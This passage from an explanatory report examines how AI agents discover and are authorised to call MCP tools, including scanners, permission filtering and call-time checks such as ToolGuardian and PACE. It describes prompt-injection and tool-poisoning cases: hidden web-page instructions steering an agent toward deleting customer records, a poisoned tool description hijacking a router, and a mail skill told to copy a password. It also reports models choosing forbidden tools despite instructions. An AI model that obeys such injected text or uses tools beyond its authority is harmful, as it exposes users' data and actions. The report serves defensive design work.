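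Scanning code for harmful behaviour has the opposite problem, because a scanner that catches most harmful tools also flags many harmless ones. Hu and colleagues tested six scanners. VirusTotal, a widely used service that combines many antivirus programs, missed almost all the harmful tools, which is unsurprising because antivirus programs rely heavily on known malware and these tools were new. Together, the six scanners caught about 92% of the real tools with harmful code inserted, but they also flagged about 66% of the 1,147 code repositories that Hu and colleagues treated as harmless.

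The combined scanners had a reported overall accuracy of 81.4%. That figure is misleading because about 86% of the test set was malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher. In a registry where 10 of 1,000 tools were harmful, the combined scanners would raise roughly 660 alerts, and only about nine would be correct. Some of the other alerts might still be useful, because some of the scanners also look for careless code.

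A single scanner can be more practical for particular threats. Cisco's scanner flagged no more than 1.9% of the harmless repositories in any category, and it caught 80% to 90% of the altered tools that copied or sent out private data. But it missed about 90% of those that searched for saved passwords and all that misused the graphics processor. A registry could block or hold back what such a scanner flags, but it would still need other checks for the rest.

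These defences also depend on different people. A registry can verify publishers, but it can't make every application pin definitions, and a user can't inspect code that runs on someone else's computer. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) matches known attacks on MCP to the party best placed to stop them. It finds that existing defences concentrate on the tools themselves, with gaps in registries, network connections and the applications that run the agents. A company can close some of these gaps with its own registry of approved servers and pinned definitions, but its staff then have to review every update.

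## Visible, discoverable and permitted tools

An agent's access to tools involves three sets. Visible tools are those whose definitions are in the model's context now. Discoverable tools are those that some search could bring into the context. Permitted tools are those the system would run if the agent called them.

Suppose a company lets an agent use 200 tools but loads only the search tool at the start. Each search returns five tools, and the agent searches ten times in one conversation.

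| Set | At the start | After one search | After ten searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0 | 5 | At most 50 |
| Discoverable | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Permitted | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The agent sees fewer than 50 tools if its searches return some of them more than once. At least 150 stay out of its context, but the system would still run any of them if the agent called it. If one of these is named delete_customer_records, hiding it makes the agent less likely to call it but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

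The set of permitted tools can grow without anyone deciding to expand it, because companies often grant access to a whole server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, and that almost all MCP applications enable new tools as servers add them. If an update added a tool named delete_repository, connected agents could use it without the user's knowledge or approval.

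Counting tools also understates what an agent can do if one of them is general-purpose. A command line can delete files, contact websites and start other programs, and no catalogue entry lists all of these effects. Hiding delete_event achieves little if the agent can run a command that deletes the same event through the calendar's web interface. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) assessed 16 tools, including a harmless terminal controller. Its most thorough analysis found that the controller could run code, start other programs and capture the screen, and at least two of its three policy systems rejected the tool. The paper calls the rejection defensible but counts it as an error, because administrators need such tools.

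### Whether search enforces least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. One might argue that tool search already does this:

1. An agent can call only the tools it can see.
2. Search shows it only tools that are relevant to its task.
3. The tools relevant to a task are the ones the agent should be allowed to use.

None of the three is true in general. If they all were, an agent that searched for its tools could do only what its task required.

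Whether an agent can call a tool it hasn't seen depends on the software that runs the call. Aklivity's *Tool Discovery*, a documentation page for a gateway that connects agents to MCP servers, says that agents can call "cold" tools, those left off the initial list, by name just as they call listed ones. With Anthropic's tool search, the developer's own software runs the tools and can accept or reject a call to one that no search returned. Anthropic also offers a strict mode, which forces the model's calls to fit the tool definitions. Anthropic builds its rules from the full list of tools, including deferred ones, so strict mode probably wouldn't block a call to an undiscovered tool.

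Models sometimes make such calls, as in the duplicate order for Tesla shares described earlier. A model could also learn a tool's name from a web page or an earlier conversation.

LiteLLM's *MCP Tool Search* describes a partial safeguard in a feature newer than LiteLLM's semantic filter. On one of the feature's endpoints, the model has to call a tool by a 32-character identifier, which it normally gets from a search and can't practically guess. But the identifier doesn't change, so one copied from an earlier conversation would still work for anyone with access to the tool.

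Search can also show a model irrelevant tools. Claude can raise Anthropic's limit of five results to as many as 10,000, which is the maximum number of deferred tools in a request, so a broad enough pattern could load the entire catalogue if it fitted in the context window. Anthropic's toolsets for operating a computer or a browser load as a unit, so when Claude discovers one, it gets every tool that the developer has enabled in it. A model that only needed to look at the screen would presumably also get the tools for clicking and typing.

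LiteLLM limits the number of results more strictly. An administrator sets a maximum between 1 and 100 (the default is five), which the model can lower but not raise. The maximum applies to each search, however, and the model can search again. The default ranking counts how many of the query's words appear anywhere in a tool's name or description, even inside other words, so a query containing "a" matches almost every tool.

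Another problem arises when a model writes its own queries, because the search measures relevance only to the query. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to delete customer records, and the model follows it by searching for "delete customer records". A perfect search would return delete_customer_records, although the user never asked to delete any records.

Even a tool that suits the user's own request may be one the agent shouldn't use. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested three models on 200 tasks designed so that the most relevant tool was forbidden. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent for an urgent $5,000 refund. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a tool for creating refunds, which a good search would have ranked first, although the agent had no authority over payments.

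The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No instructions | Prompt listed the allowed tools and forbade the rest | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68% of cases without instructions and in 4% to 37% of cases when told not to. The abstract wrongly gives the first range as the rate with instructions. The software made the models choose a tool every time, so they couldn't refuse. The design guaranteed rates of zero once the forbidden tools were off the list. The results still show that a written rule did not reliably restrict these three models, none of which is among the strongest available now.

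*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025) proposes that an authorisation server read a description of the agent's task and issue a credential with only the permissions the task needs. In the paper's tests, models showed some ability to match tasks to permissions, but did worse as tasks required more permissions. Unlike search, this approach includes an explicit decision about access, but a model can still get that decision wrong.

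### What happened when an agent saw only a few tools

Showing fewer tools may still make some attacks less likely to succeed. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested this in a simulated company with 42 tools on 12 MCP servers. Rai planted malicious instructions in the results of tool calls and checked whether the simulated systems ended up as the attacker wanted. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, with 108 runs for each of three set-ups:

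| How the agent got its tools | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| It saw all the tools | 14.8% |
| It searched the catalogue itself and wrote scripts to call the tools | 9.3% |
| Another model, called a router, chose about 2.4 tools per task, and the agent wrote scripts to call them | 0% |

Rai attributes the zero largely to the short list, which usually left out the tools the attacker needed. The agent that searched for itself had no clear advantage over the one that saw every tool, since Rai considers the difference between 14.8% and 9.3% within noise. So the apparent protection came from a set-up in which something other than the agent chose the tools.

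These tests were very small, with one agent and six tasks. Only one style of malicious instruction worked, and Rai wrote both the attacks and the defence. Zero successes in 108 independent runs would put the true success rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, but these runs repeated the same six tasks, so the uncertainty is greater.

The protection might also be weaker in a larger catalogue. If the router leaves out a needed tool, Rai's gateway by default lets the agent search the full catalogue, which makes the other tools discoverable again. The search that supplied the router's candidates found 65% of the needed tools in a catalogue of 200 but only 44% in one of 2,000, so the agent would often need this fallback.

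An attacker can also target the router. Rai added one poisoned tool to the catalogue. When the tool's description included an instruction to choose it every time, a general language model acting as the router passed it to the agent in 39 of 39 tasks. The same router never passed the tool on with either of two milder descriptions. Two other routers, which scored each tool separately, passed on the version with the explicit instruction in 62% and 69% of tasks. These figures measure how often the tool reached the agent, not how often the agent called it.

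Rai concludes that the least-privilege benefit of a short list depends on the router not having been manipulated, and that no system should treat a router's output as an authorisation decision. Embedding search doesn't follow instructions in the text it ranks, so this attack wouldn't work on it. But ToolHijacker got such searches to retrieve its tools by other means, so Rai's warning applies to them too.

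### Filtering by permission before or after the search

A system that knows which tools each user may call can remove tools the user may not call either before it searches the catalogue or after it ranks the results. LiteLLM and Aklivity filter first. LiteLLM searches only the tools that the caller's access key can reach. An administrator can set core tools for every search to return, but the search leaves out any that the caller isn't allowed to use. Aklivity narrows the catalogue to the tools the current session may use, then decides which of those to list at the start. Its search covers all the authorised tools, including those not listed. According to Partee and colleagues, Arcade's system also filters first, excluding tools outside the gateway's allowlist and access policies before ranking the rest.

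These limits depend mainly on who is calling, not on the task, so an agent with access to 200 tools can discover all 200 even if the user only wants to know the weather.

Filtering tools by permission after ranking them can leave a search with few or no results. Suppose a catalogue has 2,000 tools and a user may call 200 of them. If the system filters first, it ranks those 200 and returns the best five. If it filters afterwards, it ranks all 2,000, takes the top five and removes the forbidden ones. If permission is unrelated to relevance, each of the five has a one in ten chance of being permitted, so the list would contain 0.5 tools on average and would be empty for 59% of searches.

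The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates than needed. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of document search, gives the condition under which this still fails. If the system fetches α times as many candidates as it needs, the list comes up short whenever the forbidden share of the candidates exceeds

1 − 1/α

In the example, the search fetches 50 candidates for a list of five, so α is 10 and the list has fewer than five tools when more than 90% of the candidates are forbidden. That would happen in about 43% of searches. Results would be much worse for some requests, because permissions are often set by subject. If an analytics agent searches for something related to payments, all 50 candidates could be payment tools that it isn't allowed to use.

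The measurements of this problem come from document search. *flexvec* (2026) describes an agent searching for messages of one type, which made up 3,961 of 240,000 entries. The system took the 200 closest matches and then removed those of the wrong type, which left one result. It gave no warning that the other 3,960 were never considered. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), filtering after the search prevented any leaks between customers, but the share of relevant passages in the top five fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. This was close to a worst case, because the test used artificial embeddings that made different customers' texts nearly identical.

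Even when forbidden tools are filtered out first, a search without a relevance threshold returns the nearest permitted tools, whether or not any of them suits the request. Uppala tried 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, and this time let the models decline to call anything. With the forbidden tools removed, Llama 3.1 8B still called a tool for 71% of the requests, Qwen 2.5 7B for 14% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 1%. Permission filtering therefore doesn't prevent the harmful substitutions described earlier.

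**Changes to permissions.** Filtering after the search can respond faster when someone loses access. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, it can check each result against the authoritative record, whereas a filter inside the search index may be out of date. A company could use both, filtering in the index to fill the list with permitted tools, then checking those few results against current permissions before the model sees them.

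If search results are not filtered by permission, the model reads the names and descriptions of forbidden tools, including any malicious instructions in them. *Securing the Agent* reports that unfiltered search exposed another customer's text in 52% of queries in its tests. Filtering after the search removes this text but can still reveal that forbidden tools exist. For example, a list of three results instead of the usual five suggests that there are two tools the user is not allowed to see.

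Exact scores can also reveal words in hidden descriptions. If one BM25 index covers all 2,000 tools, the weight of a word depends on how many descriptions contain it, including forbidden ones. By the formula given earlier, a word found in one description has a weight of 7.20, and a word found in two has a weight of 6.69. A user who can see only one of those two descriptions could work out from exact scores that a hidden one also contains the word. Cosine similarity doesn't leak in this way, because it depends only on the request and one tool. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) is about attacks that recover hidden text from systems that filter after the search.

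Filtering first avoids these traces if the system also calculates the word weights from the permitted tools alone. Error messages can still reveal that a hidden tool exists if they differ from the messages for nonexistent tools. LiteLLM gives the same message for an identifier that doesn't exist and one the caller may not use, so callers can't use it to discover which identifiers exist. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that returns "not found" when an agent asks about a tool outside its permissions and "forbidden" when the agent tries to call it. In the printed code, calling a made-up name would also return "forbidden", so this reply doesn't confirm that a tool exists.

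Two other designs look like permission filters but are weaker. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) allows at most one higher-risk tool in a list, but if too few tools pass its rules, it puts rejected ones back to fill the list. This is reasonable as a preference for safer tools but would defeat a ban. *TRACE* (2026) has a language model filter tools by permission as the first step in its reasoning. The model excludes a tool only if the user has none of the permissions the tool requires, so a tool that needs two permissions could pass when the user has one. Uppala's results also suggest that some models would apply such a rule unreliably.

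### Checking each call

An agent may be allowed to use send_message but not to send Maria's contract to a stranger. Whether a call is allowed depends on the recipient and the contents, which aren't known when the search runs. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) partly addresses this by ranking complete calls. In its tests, each candidate specifies the tool, the records it would affect and, where relevant, the size of a discount. The system removes unauthorised calls before ranking, and the agent can choose to do nothing. But the candidates come from a fixed list, while a typical agent writes its own arguments.

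Other systems therefore check the call when the agent makes it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that systems should decide at this point whether to allow the call. The person who made the request, the model that chose the action and the software that holds the password may all be separate. A valid password lets the agent reach a service without showing that the user wanted this particular action.

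Documentation from several companies separates finding a tool from authorising its use. A sample program from OpenFGA, an authorisation system, filters tools when the agent connects and checks permission for the specific resource when a tool runs. AWS advises developers to write policies based on the user's role and the tool's inputs, and treats semantic tool search as a separate step. LiteLLM and Aklivity check permissions again on each call, but the checks they describe cover which tools a caller may use, not whether the call serves the user's request.

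#### ToolGuardian

ToolGuardian compares each tool call with what the current task allows. Before anyone uses a tool, the system examines its description, source code and behaviour in test runs to collect facts such as whether it reads files or contacts the internet. When the agent makes a call, the system applies a set of rules to these facts, the task's permissions and the agent's earlier calls. For example, a weather request may justify contacting the internet, but the same action could be unsafe after the agent has read private files.

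Two tools that are harmless separately can cause harm together. In one case, an agent reads private records from a database and then tries to update a project on GitHub. ToolGuardian blocks the update because it would send the records to an outside service. A tool search can't detect this risk, because both tools may be relevant to the request.

Ravindran and Deochake tested three versions of the rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several. One version used formal logic, one used ordinary program code and one used a language model. All three made the right decision every time. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so this result mostly shows that the rules worked as intended.

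The tests with some rules removed are more informative. Without the rules about combinations of calls, the ordinary program still got all 12 single-call scenarios right but wrongly allowed four of the eight others. The language model's accuracy fell to 75% without explicit rules in its prompt. That is barely better than the 70% it would have scored by blocking everything, since the reported figures imply that 14 of the 20 scenarios called for a block. The model wrongly blocked four of the six legitimate scenarios.

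#### PACE

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why checking a tool before admitting it can't replace checking its calls. They describe two versions of a mail skill with identical code, which sends whatever text the model writes. One version has instructions to use a fixed template, and the other has instructions to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who reads only the code can't tell them apart, and the difference becomes apparent only when the model proposes a message.

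Just before each call runs, PACE checks it against permissions derived from the user's authenticated request, which set limits on things such as purpose, resources, arguments and budget. Nothing the model writes or reads can extend these permissions. If the user asks the agent to tell Maria about a meeting, a message to a stranger should fail this check whether or not the agent found the tool through a search. PACE also records where information came from and looks for paths by which secrets or untrusted text could influence a harmful action. It can block the call or change it to break the path.

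The researchers tested PACE on eight security benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. In 79 comparisons, each covering one attack type and one model, PACE had the lowest attack success rate 62 times and tied for the lowest 14 times. On MCPTox, the tool-poisoning benchmark described earlier, the success rate of the most successful attack type fell from 32.5% to 0% with Qwen, from 56.5% to 2.6% with DeepSeek and from 86.9% to 2.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna. PACE's weakest result was on InjecAgent, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

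They also ran a search that kept revising its attacks in response to the defence. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none of the 30 against PACE. With so few cases, the attack's true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

The study's mathematical guarantees apply to PACE-C, a stricter version of the system, and don't fully cover PACE-P, the version it tested. PACE-P can allow a call that the information-path check had blocked if the permission check approves it, and can alter some calls without checking them again. PACE also relies on correct descriptions of each tool's effects. Li and colleagues prepared these descriptions and the policies separately for each benchmark.

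On the full benchmarks, PACE lowered agents' performance on ordinary tasks by at most three points. In a smaller set of 1,167 cases with a different mix of tasks, performance on the AgentDyn benchmark fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. In the same set, the permission check appeared to matter most. On AgentDojo, either check alone stopped every attack, but performance was 64.6% with only the permission check and 13.6% with only the information-path check, compared with 76.8% without a defence.

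*ToolFence* (2026) also derives permissions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. It uses language models to classify the tools' effects and to write the permissions. This saves people from describing every tool by hand, but a mistake in either step could give the agent too many permissions or too few.

Permitted calls can still leak data, even if each one is checked against a list of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and email a supplier could put the records in the email. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) addresses this by giving the agent a reference to sensitive data instead of the data itself. The agent can pass the reference to an approved tool but can't copy the contents into a message. The paper also tested a limit on the whole session, which couldn't stop such leaks without also halting unrelated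 work.
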